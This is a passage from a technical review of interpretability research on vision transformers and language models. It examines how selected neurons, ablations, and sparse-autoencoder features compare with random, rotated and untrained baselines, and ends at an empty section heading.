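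They also compared two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B whose strongest examples both appeared to be JavaScript code. They used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. On a scale where 1 means perfect selection, the Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 and the other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The control is closer here because it shares the Rosetta neuron's layer and apparent theme. The comparison shows that neurons with similar top examples can differ greatly in the rest of their activity, although one pair is little evidence of how common such differences are.

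### The trend with model size

The number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the number of neurons in the model, roughly in proportion to the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons would have about five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall to about a third of its earlier value. The rule therefore becomes stricter as models grow, which by itself could raise the Rosetta neurons' rate.

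The formula for the selection gap gives a rough size for this effect. The top 6% of neurons by some quantity average 1.98 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 2% average 2.42. If that quantity had the same relation to the score in both models, the Rosetta neurons' advantage would grow by about a fifth even with no change in how understandable the neurons are overall. Stricter selection can't explain why the rate fell among the other neurons, because selecting fewer neurons leaves more good ones among the rest.

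That fall could have a different cause, such as a larger share of dead neurons in bigger models. The images also changed with model size, and differences between generators could affect how coherent the top images look. In the OpenCLIP comparison, one family of diffusion models generated the images for the three smallest sizes, and a different family generated them for each of the two largest. The DINOv2 comparison used a single family of generators, which makes its trend somewhat easier to interpret, though larger models were still paired with larger generators.

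DINOv3 is an exception, as its number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues hypothesize that this may be because its training constrains internal representations to keep certain statistics from earlier in training. The count does not show whether DINOv3's Rosetta neurons are easier to understand than its other neurons.

### The original Rosetta study

The method comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. It compared units in eight image models, mostly convolutional but including two vision transformers, DINO-ViT and MAE. Its matching rule was looser, requiring only that each unit be among the other's five nearest neighbours. The researchers used 1,600 images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. Grouping units with similar activation maps typically produced about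 50 shared concepts per dataset, including object parts, colours, contours and shading.

The researchers identified these concepts by looking at examples and did not score a random control set. The study therefore shows that units with recognisable shared responses exist in very different models, but does not estimate how much easier they are to understand than other units.

The paper tested whether the matched units help a generator reconstruct a given photograph. Using their activations as an additional target raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of similarity to the original, from 13.99 to 15.42. But the baseline used no units, so the gain might not be specific to matched units.

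Two examples in *Rosetta Neurons* show that matched units can still be described incorrectly. Photographs alone suggested that one matched unit might respond to hats, but images optimised to activate it showed that it responded to the colour red. In the other example, matched units in two models were active where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though the tongue was not visible, so "tongue" would have been a misleading description of what activated them. *Rosetta Neurons* lists such spurious correlations as a limitation of the method.

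### Activation statistics of universal neurons in GPT-2

If neurons with counterparts in other models also had distinctive activation statistics, a researcher might be able to find them without a second model. The best evidence on this comes from language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. For each neuron in one version, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text, and averaged the four values. They then subtracted the average obtained after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation, so an average of 0.75 before mixing and 0.20 after would give an excess correlation of 0.55.

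They called neurons with an excess above 0.5 universal. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4.2% in the small version. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and that most remain universal as training continues, especially those in later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the activation statistics of universal neurons with those of all neurons in the same layer, to control for differences between layers. They measured each neuron's input to the GELU, before the nonlinearity flattens negative values. Universal neurons had a lower mean and a lower firing frequency than most, but very high skewness and kurtosis. Their inputs were usually negative and occasionally strongly positive, as expected of neurons that respond to a single rare feature. The other neurons typically had a skewness near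 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution.

The universal neurons often had clear meanings. Some responded to one word or letter, others to a grammatical form or a topic. The researchers found this by inspecting universal neurons and running automated tests for particular features, which does not give a rate to compare with random neurons. Many of the universal neurons also duplicated one another, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. If a selected set contains many near-duplicates, its average is less precise than it would be with the same number of distinct neurons.

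High kurtosis among universal neurons also doesn't mean that most neurons with high kurtosis are universal. Suppose that 1.3% of neurons are universal and half of these are in the top 5% of their layer by kurtosis. Then only $0.013 \times 0.5/0.05 = 13\%$ of the neurons in that top group would be universal, which is ten times the share in a random sample. This calculation doesn't show whether the other 87% would be easier to understand than random neurons.

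### Rankings by ordinary activation statistics

A limited search found no study that ranks a vision transformer's neurons by mean, maximum, variance or firing frequency and compares the interpretability scores of the highest-ranked neurons with those of random ones. Zimmermann and colleagues report related human results on sparseness, but these are correlations within random samples and are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

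Two findings from GPT-2 suggest caution in choosing neurons by weight size or firing frequency. Gurnee and colleagues expected neurons with large weights to be especially interesting, because training penalises large weights. Most of those they examined were not, and many simply responded to the start of a text, though one had an unusual role in controlling how uncertain the model's predictions were. They also found that the neurons that fired most often had low excess correlations, so ranking by firing frequency would favour neurons without close counterparts. These findings may not hold for image models.

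For vision transformers, the nearest examples use more complicated rules or different units. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) examined 24,576 outputs of feed-forward networks in CLIP ViT-L/14, which are the numbers after the second matrix and not the neurons in the hidden layer. It gave priority to units with low entropy, a measure of how evenly a unit's responses are spread over different features. If $a_i$ is the share of recorded feature occurrences that belong to feature $i$, the entropy is

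$$-\sum_i a_i\log a_i .$$

The paper selects low-entropy units because it considers them more likely to represent meaningful features. A comparison with random units would test that assumption.

Entropy can also favour units with very little data. A unit with two recorded occurrences, both of the same feature, has an entropy of 0. A unit with 990 occurrences of one feature and 10 of another has an entropy of about 0.06, using natural logarithms, although its selectivity is much better established. The first unit would rank higher unless the procedure required a minimum number of occurrences.

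*Complete or Sparse* (2026) measures the interpretability of single units and their highest correlation with any unit in another model. It applies the automated interpretability score of Zimmermann and colleagues to two vision transformers, among other networks. In the transformers, the units are the 768 coordinates of the class token in ViT-B/16 and the 384 in a small DINOv2 model, rather than feed-forward neurons. The matching measure takes the absolute value of the correlation, so two units count as a good match even if one is active exactly where the other is inactive.

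Most of the data for a direct test on feed-forward neurons already exist, because Dravid and colleagues had to compute the mean and standard deviation of every neuron's activations to calculate their correlations. Sending GPT-5.4 the top images for the 500 neurons with the highest variance in each model would show whether ranking by variance does better than random selection, and how much of the Rosetta neurons' advantage it reproduces.

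## Removing selected neurons and removing random ones

Interpretability scores concern what activates a neuron. Whether the model needs that neuron is a separate question, which researchers usually study by ablation. They disable a selected set of neurons, disable equally many random ones, and compare the damage to the model's output. If $D(S)$ is the drop in accuracy after disabling the selected set $S$, and $R_1, \dots, R_K$ are random control sets of the same size, the result is

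$$D(S) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(R_k).$$

The comparison needs more than one random set, because random sets differ in how much damage their removal does. Even with three random sets, a selected set that was no different from a random draw would do the most damage of the four a quarter of the time.

### Ways to disable a neuron

To disable a neuron, researchers replace its activation $a$ with some other value $c$. Zeroing sets $c$ to 0, mean replacement uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset, and resampling uses its activation on a different input. Since a feed-forward neuron's activation scales a fixed output vector $v$, the replacement moves the token by $(c-a)v$. If the neuron's activations have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared length of that move is

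$$\underbrace{\|v\|^2(\sigma^2+\mu^2)}_{\text{zeroing}}, \qquad \underbrace{\|v\|^2\sigma^2}_{\text{mean replacement}}, \qquad \underbrace{2\|v\|^2\sigma^2}_{\text{resampling}} .$$

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean disturbs the token least. Zeroing the activation disturbs the token more than resampling does if the mean's absolute value is larger than the standard deviation.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared these methods on randomly drawn neurons in ViT-B/16 and three language models. These neurons are outputs of the attention heads, not feed-forward neurons, and most have activations spread evenly around zero. For such neurons, the formula predicts that zeroing and mean replacement do similar damage and resampling does more. The ViT-B/16 results matched this prediction. Disabling half of the attention neurons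 lowered accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zeroing or mean replacement, and to 39.3% with resampling. The resampled activations came from images of random pixels, which probably did more damage than activations from other photographs would have.

Accuracy also varied with which neurons were disabled. The reported spread across three random draws was 1.8 to 5.4 points, depending on the method. With 90% of the neurons disabled, accuracy was at most 0.5% for every method, so a test at that level could not distinguish a selected set from a random one.

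In convolutional networks trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its mean was significantly more damaging than setting it to zero. The formula suggests the opposite, so the size of the disturbance does not fully explain the damage. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit is often exactly zero, so later layers often receive that value, while the unit's mean may be a value it rarely takes. GELU neurons have no such off state, and I would not assume that either result carries over to them.

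### Why larger activations make random neurons a weak control

Suppose two neurons have output vectors of length 1. On three images, neuron A has activations of 9, 10 and 11, and neuron B has activations of 0, 0 and 3. The table shows how far each method moves the token, measured as the square root of the average squared distance.

| Neuron | Mean activation | Zeroing | Mean replacement | Resampling |
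|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

A rule that selects the most active neurons would pick A, and a random control set would consist mostly of neurons like B. Zeroing A moves the token almost six times as far as zeroing B, so it may well do more damage. But A's activation is nearly the same on every image, so it carries little information about which image the model is processing. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean disturbs the token more for B than for A.

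The random set therefore controls for the number of neurons removed, but not for how far removing them pushes the model from its normal state. A better control would use random neurons with similar values of $|a|\,\|v\|$. Matching on activation alone is not enough, because the scale of a neuron's activations is arbitrary. Replacing activations with their means in both sets also helps, although neurons with high variance still cause larger disturbances.

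### Class selectivity in convolutional networks

The best-known dispute about selection and importance concerns class-selective units, which respond much more strongly to one image class than to the others. Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time and measured the effect on test loss. In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. They also found no sign that selective units mattered more in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

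Depth probably contributes to the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it, because selectivity rose with depth while removals in early layers did more damage. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and later layers showed none. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

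Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides what a selective unit does. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points.

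They confirmed that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but found that it reduced accuracy more on the class each unit affected most. This second measure is the largest of 365 class accuracy drops, so noise inflates it. If the drops were pure noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the largest would still be about 6 points. However, removing random directions from the same layer produced smaller maximum drops than removing units, which noise alone would not explain.

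Zhou and colleagues also compared removing selected units with removing random ones. For each class, they repeatedly removed the unit whose loss reduced that class's accuracy most. Removing five units this way reduced class accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This shows that a few units matter greatly to each class, but not that an activation statistic can find them, because the units were chosen by how much their removal reduced accuracy.

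Removing units one at a time can also miss redundancy. If two units carry the same information, removing just one may do nothing, even if removing both would do harm. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) reports that removing many neurons together often does more damage than the single removals added up. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the paper's cumulative tests suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial, although its single-unit tests agreed with the results of Morcos and colleagues.

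All of these experiments remove units from networks that had learned to rely on them. *Selectivity considered harmful* instead changed the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI},$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Discouraging it raised the accuracy of a ResNet18 by over 2% on Tiny ImageNet. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could fall to about a twentieth of its usual level at a cost of only about 2% in accuracy. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

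These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, because a trained network can depend on a bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if it could have learned to recognise them without one.

### Neuron paths in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, select one feed-forward neuron per layer for each image. They call the resulting chain a neuron path. Let $F_x$ be the probability the model gives to the correct label of image $x$, and let $\bar w_n$ be the activation of the selected neuron in layer $n$. They scale all the selected activations together by a factor $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, and compute

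$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_n \bar w_n \int_0^1 \sum_l \frac{\partial F_x(\alpha \bar w_1, \dots, \alpha \bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha .$$

The search starts at the first layer and adds the neuron in each layer that gives the highest score. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by its own gradient and by the other neurons' gradients, so a strongly active neuron can raise the score even if it has no effect of its own. If the formula used only each neuron's own gradient, the score would equal the change in probability when the neurons go from zero to their normal activations. The extra terms explain how the reported score for ViT-L/32 can be 1.01, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

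Wang and colleagues compared their paths with an earlier gradient-based method and with choosing the neuron with the largest activation in each layer. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after zeroing the selected neurons. MAE-B/16 is a transformer pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

| Selection rule | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
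| Largest activation | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |
| Earlier gradient method | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Neuron path | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |

The row for the largest activation is the most relevant to selection by activation statistics. Zeroing the 12 most active neurons in ViT-B/16, one per layer, changed accuracy by the equivalent of 35 images in 50,000. Removing neurons with large activations therefore doesn't guarantee large damage, and each study needs to be checked for the confound in the example of neurons A and B. Removing the most active neurons did have an effect in MAE-B/16, but the comparison has no random control, so it doesn't show whether they matter more than random ones in that model.

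The bottom row overstates how well the method would work on new images. The method selects neurons by how much they support an image's correct label, then removes them and tests whether the model still gives that label to the same image. Doubling the selected neurons' activations raised accuracy by 2.0 points in ViT-B/16, but this can't improve predictions on unlabelled images because selecting the neurons requires the correct label.

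Another experiment used separate images for selection and testing. For each class, Wang and colleagues found the five neurons per layer selected most often across 40 images, zeroed all the others, and tested the model on ten new images of that class. Accuracy was 54.1% with neurons selected by score and 53.2% with neurons selected by activation. With 10,000 test images, a gap of 0.9 points could be due to chance.

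Both figures are helped by choosing which neurons to keep according to the class of each test image. If the neurons kept for zebras push the model towards "zebra" whatever the image shows, accuracy on zebra photographs will be high even if the model barely recognises zebras. Testing zebra photographs with the neurons kept for another class would measure this effect.

### Neurons selected for one group of images

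In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) selected feed-forward neurons in a ViT-Base model for each of 20 broad categories in the CIFAR-100 dataset. To find neurons that are unusually active for a category, they divided each neuron's average absolute activation on one set of images by its average on another. The printed formula puts the category's average in the denominator, which would rank the least relevant neurons highest, so the fraction is presumably inverted.

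This ratio avoids one part of the activation-size problem. Doubling a neuron's activations doubles both averages and leaves the ratio almost unchanged, so the rule does not automatically favour strongly active neurons.

The researchers removed neurons until accuracy on the chosen category had fallen by a target of 50% or 80%. Since that drop was set in advance, the informative result is how much accuracy fell on the other categories. Related categories tended to lose accuracy together, such as insects and other invertebrates, or fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles. At the 80% target, the damage was much less specific to the chosen category than at the 50% target.

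The selected sets contained 12.5% of the neurons on average, or about 4,600 in a model of this size. Removing that many random neurons would probably also reduce accuracy, and some categories may be more fragile than others. The study's "random" comparison is a randomly initialised model, used to compare how the selected sets overlap. Without a test that removes equally many random neurons from the trained model, it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss is specific to the selected neurons.

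### Register neurons

Some vision transformers produce a few patch tokens with very large norms, mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that these outliers disappear from the patches of DINOv2 if the model is trained with extra tokens, called registers, which take on the large norms instead. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Jiang, Dravid and colleagues traced the outliers in models without registers to a few feed-forward neurons.

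The selection rule averages each neuron's activation over the outlier patches of many images, considering only layers before the outliers appear, and takes the neurons with the highest averages. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a patch counts as an outlier if its token's norm exceeds 75, and the rule selects ten "register neurons". The rule depends on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% of token norms in each model, which gives outliers even in a model whose tokens all have similar norms.

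Zeroing the ten neurons, which make up 0.03% of the model's total, reduced ImageNet accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. The researchers did not report the accuracy after zeroing ten random neurons, but they used random neurons as controls in a related experiment. They copied each register neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and zeroed the neuron everywhere else, which moved the outlier to that patch. The same procedure failed with an equal number of random neurons from each layer.

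They then gave the random neurons the high activations of the register neurons, and this failed too. Because this control accounts for activation size, the difference must lie largely in the neurons' output vectors. The register neurons they examined did have unusually large weights in a few dimensions.

Two further results show why zeroing the register neurons was so damaging. When Jiang and colleagues moved the activations to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. It also returned to 71.3% when they kept the neurons at zero and gave each attention head an additional key and value that were the same for every image. The model's attention layers therefore needed something constant, rather than the neurons' responses to a particular image.

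Mean replacement would probably not have revealed this. If a neuron has an activation of 20 on two of 196 patches and zero on the rest, its mean over patches is about 0.2. Setting every patch to that mean removes the outliers almost as thoroughly as zeroing does, but keeps the neuron's average contribution the same.

### Importance and interpretability

A judge who saw the top-activating images of a register neuron might describe it as a detector of sky or blank walls. That description could predict the neuron's activations reasonably well and still miss its role in the model. Jiang and colleagues point out that correlating activations with image features cannot reveal such a role. These neurons are important to the output, but they are not necessarily monosemantic detectors of a visual feature.

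A neuron can also be easy to understand yet seem unimportant when removed. In the last block of a model whose output depends only on the class token, a neuron's patch activations may follow a clear feature, but zeroing them doesn't change the output. An understandable neuron with a close duplicate may also seem unimportant when researchers remove it alone. The bed unit in AlexNet is understandable, but it is important for only a few classes.

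A removal experiment measures how much a model's output depends on a set of neurons, given a particular replacement method and measure of damage. If removing neurons selected by their activations does more damage than removing random ones, this is not evidence that people would understand the selected neurons better.

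## Learned features, random directions and untrained networks as comparisons

Random neurons also serve as a baseline for new methods. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder usually claim that its features are easier to understand than the model's own neurons, and they test this by scoring a random sample of each. The result is again a difference between two averages, but here random neurons are compared with learned features instead of selected neurons. A large difference supports the method but doesn't show which neurons are worth examining.

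### Features against neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison of this kind in a one-layer language model. According to a summary of the same name by Anthropic, where the researchers worked, they decomposed the model's 512 feed-forward neurons into more than 4,000 features. Each feature is a weighted sum of neuron activations. A rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The neurons were a weak baseline, however, because individual neurons can respond to many unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

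In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder features with neurons in a blind test. They trained the autoencoders on the token vectors that pass from block to block, drew 640 units per layer at random from the pooled features and neurons, and showed raters the images and patches that activated each unit most. Raters judged whether each unit was interpretable, answering yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0). The researchers and 16 students without expertise in the field both rated the features significantly higher than the neurons in every layer. If half of the 640 units were features, the difference between the two mean ratings in a layer has a standard error of at most 0.04 from the sampling of units.

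Ratings were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features, such as the space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene, were hard to recognise because they were abstract. The raters judged whether the displayed images had a common theme, but did not have to predict activations on new images.

Kim and colleagues do not define "neuron", but they appear to mean the coordinates of the token vector, as Pach and colleagues did, rather than the hidden units of the feed-forward network. These coordinates are probably a weaker baseline than feed-forward neurons. Each feed-forward neuron has its own nonlinearity, which encourages individual neurons to represent distinct features, but no nonlinearity acts on a single coordinate of the token vector. One could rotate all the token vectors and adjust the weights to compensate without changing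 the model's output, apart from a complication in layer normalisation. The study is therefore good evidence that features are clearer than these coordinates, but weaker evidence that they are clearer than feed-forward neurons.

Kim and colleagues also used random units as a baseline for importance. They kept a chosen set $C$ of units, replaced the rest with their median activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the target class survived:

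$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)} .$$

Here $m$ is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, $G$ is the full set of units and $\emptyset$ is the empty set. The table gives $f$ in per cent, averaged over sets of different sizes and over 1,500 ImageNet images. The selected units are those with the largest estimated effect on the output.

| Units kept | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
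|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Random features did only 2 to 5 points better than random neurons, so most of the features' advantage appears when researchers select them. In CLIP, selection raised scores by 55 points for features and 7 for neurons. Only the comparison with random neurons revealed that an earlier version of the selection rule, which used uncorrected gradients, had failed in the ViT, where the neurons it picked scored 23.0%, slightly below the random ones.

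### Unequal filtering

A comparison can favour one side before anyone has scored a unit. Suppose a share $d$ of the neurons are dead and score $s_d$ on average, while the live ones score $s_l$. The average over all neurons is

$$(1-d)\,s_l + d\,s_d ,$$

and dropping the dead neurons raises it by $d(s_l - s_d)$. If 20% of neurons are dead and score 50%, and the rest score 80%, the unfiltered mean is 74%. Now suppose a study drops dead features but keeps dead neurons. Live features that also score 80% will appear 6 points better than neurons, although the live units on both sides are equally understandable.

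Kim and colleagues describe no rule for dropping dead units before the ratings. This is unlikely to have favored the features, because autoencoders often have dead features, and any that stayed in the sample would have lowered the features' average rating. Coordinates of the token vector are rarely dead, because every block adds to them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show how to report the removal of rarely active features. They compared several kinds of autoencoder on language models and dropped features active less than once per million tokens from all of them. This removed between 0.1% and 1% of the features. Even if the dropped features had scored 50% and the rest 90%, removing 1% of the features would change the average score by only 0.4 points.

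The same rule would work less well for comparing features with neurons in a vision transformer. A set of 50,000 images with 196 patches each has about ten million patches, so firing once per million patches means firing on only about ten, which is too few to fill a list of 20 top-activating images. A GELU neuron whose activation always stays between 2.99 and 3.01 is dead, but it would pass a rule based on firing frequency because it fires on every patch.

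### What random neurons cannot show

Suppose learned features average 0.90 on a forced-choice test where guessing gives 0.50, and random neurons average 0.80. The neurons belong to a trained network, so this comparison doesn't measure how much of their 0.30 above chance is due to training. If neurons in an untrained copy of the network scored 0.75, training would account for 0.05 of that 0.30.

Untrained neurons can score above chance because similar inputs produce similar activations under almost any weights. Take a neuron whose $d$ input weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For two inputs $x$ and $y$, the expected squared difference between the neuron's weighted sums is

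$$E\big[(w \cdot x - w \cdot y)^2\big] = \frac{\|x-y\|^2}{d} .$$

An untrained neuron has nearly identical activations for two nearly identical patches of blue sky. If one patch ranks near the top for that neuron, the other probably does too, and a judge may conclude that the neuron detects sky.

Selection rules can benefit from the same effect. If choosing high-kurtosis neurons raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.85 in a trained network and from 0.70 to 0.75 in an untrained one, the 0.05 gain would not be evidence that the rule finds features the network has learned. Dravid and colleagues used untrained networks to check their procedure for finding Rosetta neurons, but this tests the matching, not the interpretability score.

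### Rotating a trained layer

Random directions in a trained network test something narrower, namely whether its neurons are clearer than arbitrary mixtures of them. Let $r$ be the vector of activations in a layer and $Q$ a random rotation, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. The rotated activations are $r' = Qr$. If the next layer multiplies $r$ by a matrix $W$, then using $WQ^\top$ on the rotated activations gives

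$$WQ^\top r' = WQ^\top Q r = Wr .$$

Rotating the layer changes neither the network's output nor the information in the layer, so any loss of interpretability must come from the change of axes.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied this test to AlexNet. They counted the distinct labelled concepts, such as objects and textures, that matched a unit in the layer. The count fell as they rotated the layer further from its original axes, so the units in that convolutional network were more than arbitrary directions.

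Rotation can hide a clear neuron. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, a random direction typically gives each neuron a weight of only 0.018, so a neuron with an activation of 8 on zebras adds about 0.14 to the direction's total. If the other neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the total also has a standard deviation of about 1, and the zebras hardly stand out. Rotation would change little in a layer whose neurons were already mixtures of many features.

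The rotated layer still comes from a trained network, so a high score for random directions could reflect either what the layer as a whole has learned or the images alone. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comparison with an untrained network.

### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for learned features. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

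- the normal trained model
- a model with all weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained vectors for words left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every word, so that the same word never looked the same twice

They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described each feature from examples and then judged whether highlighted words in other texts had activated it. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

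In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer advantage. If the standard deviation is 0.15, which is only a guess, the difference in one layer would have a standard error of 0.02 with 100 features on each side. The comparison could therefore miss a gap of a few points in a single layer, but not a large one.

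Features in the trained and randomised models did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different words, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature active on one word has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, whereas features in the randomised ones tended to stay tied to one or a few words. A feature that detects a single word is easy to describe and its activation is easy to predict, so it can score as well as one that detects an abstract topic.

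One objection is that a random network can still carry structure from its input. Most words are absent from most positions in a text, so the input is already sparse, and random layers may preserve or even strengthen that sparsity. The autoencoder would then be describing something real. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility and use small simulations to show that it is plausible. The features would then be accurate descriptions, but a high score would still not be evidence of learning, which was the point in dispute.

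The result also does not hold everywhere. Heap and colleagues note that automated scores did separate trained from random models in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformers. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. Their explanation is that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way words are.

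It is hard to say which of these cases a vision transformer would resemble. Unlike words, image patches almost never recur exactly. But the model adds the same vector to a given patch position in every image, even before training, so an untrained vision transformer could yield a clear feature for the top left corner. Kim and colleagues found sharp position features in early layers, along with many features for colours and lines. Those are the features an untrained network seems most likely to reproduce, so the high ratings in early layers are the weakest evidence of learning.

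### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder assigns each feature a direction for rebuilding the original activations. They fixed the decoder at random values in one baseline and the encoder in another. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change during training but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

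The table shows results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The second column is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. The third is the accuracy of predicting a concept from a single feature, where chance is 0.5. The last column measures how well one can edit a fact about a subject without changing other facts.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Targeted editing |
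|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all the layers and models that Korznikov and colleagues tested, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on prediction and editing, even with only three training runs each. Their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong. Their summary gives baseline scores of 0.69 for prediction and 0.73 for editing, compared with 0.72 on both for fully trained autoencoders, but the 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the nearly random one, and neither achieves both. The gaps are still small enough to support their more modest claim that a good score on these tests is not enough evidence that the features are meaningful.

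To measure interpretability, they sampled 200 live features per autoencoder. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating texts, then used the description to classify 100 texts, half of which activated the feature. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a nearly random decoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The random-encoder version is the most relevant here because the score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Learned activation patterns were evidently much easier to describe than random ones.

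The nearly random decoder also has more freedom than its name suggests. Let $u$ be its random starting direction and $f$ a meaningful direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The vector

$$v = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1 and satisfies the limit, yet its cosine similarity with $f$ is 0.6. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a meaningful direction is extremely unlikely to lie within the permitted distance of any starting point, but a feature does not need perfect alignment to be useful. In a stricter test they raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31. Prediction then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

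They discuss another objection, that an autoencoder may represent concepts by groups of features, so single features are the wrong thing to test. They reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time. They add that when five features together predict a concept, the best baseline's accuracy is still only 3% to 8% lower in relative terms, for example 0.83 against 0.90. The reply is fair for interpretability scores, which are also computed for one unit at a time.

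A random sample of an autoencoder's learned features may also leave out much of what the network contains, especially anything rare, because the autoencoder may not have found it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all the recovered features were frequent ones.

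Their one comparison in a vision transformer is informal. For four layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, they displayed images for features from trained autoencoders and from autoencoders with entirely random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They did not score the images, so the size of any difference is unknown. They displayed only features that were active less than 0.1% of the time. Random weights are not trained to produce such sparse activity, so the random features that passed this filter may have been an unusual minority.

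## Designing a fair comparison

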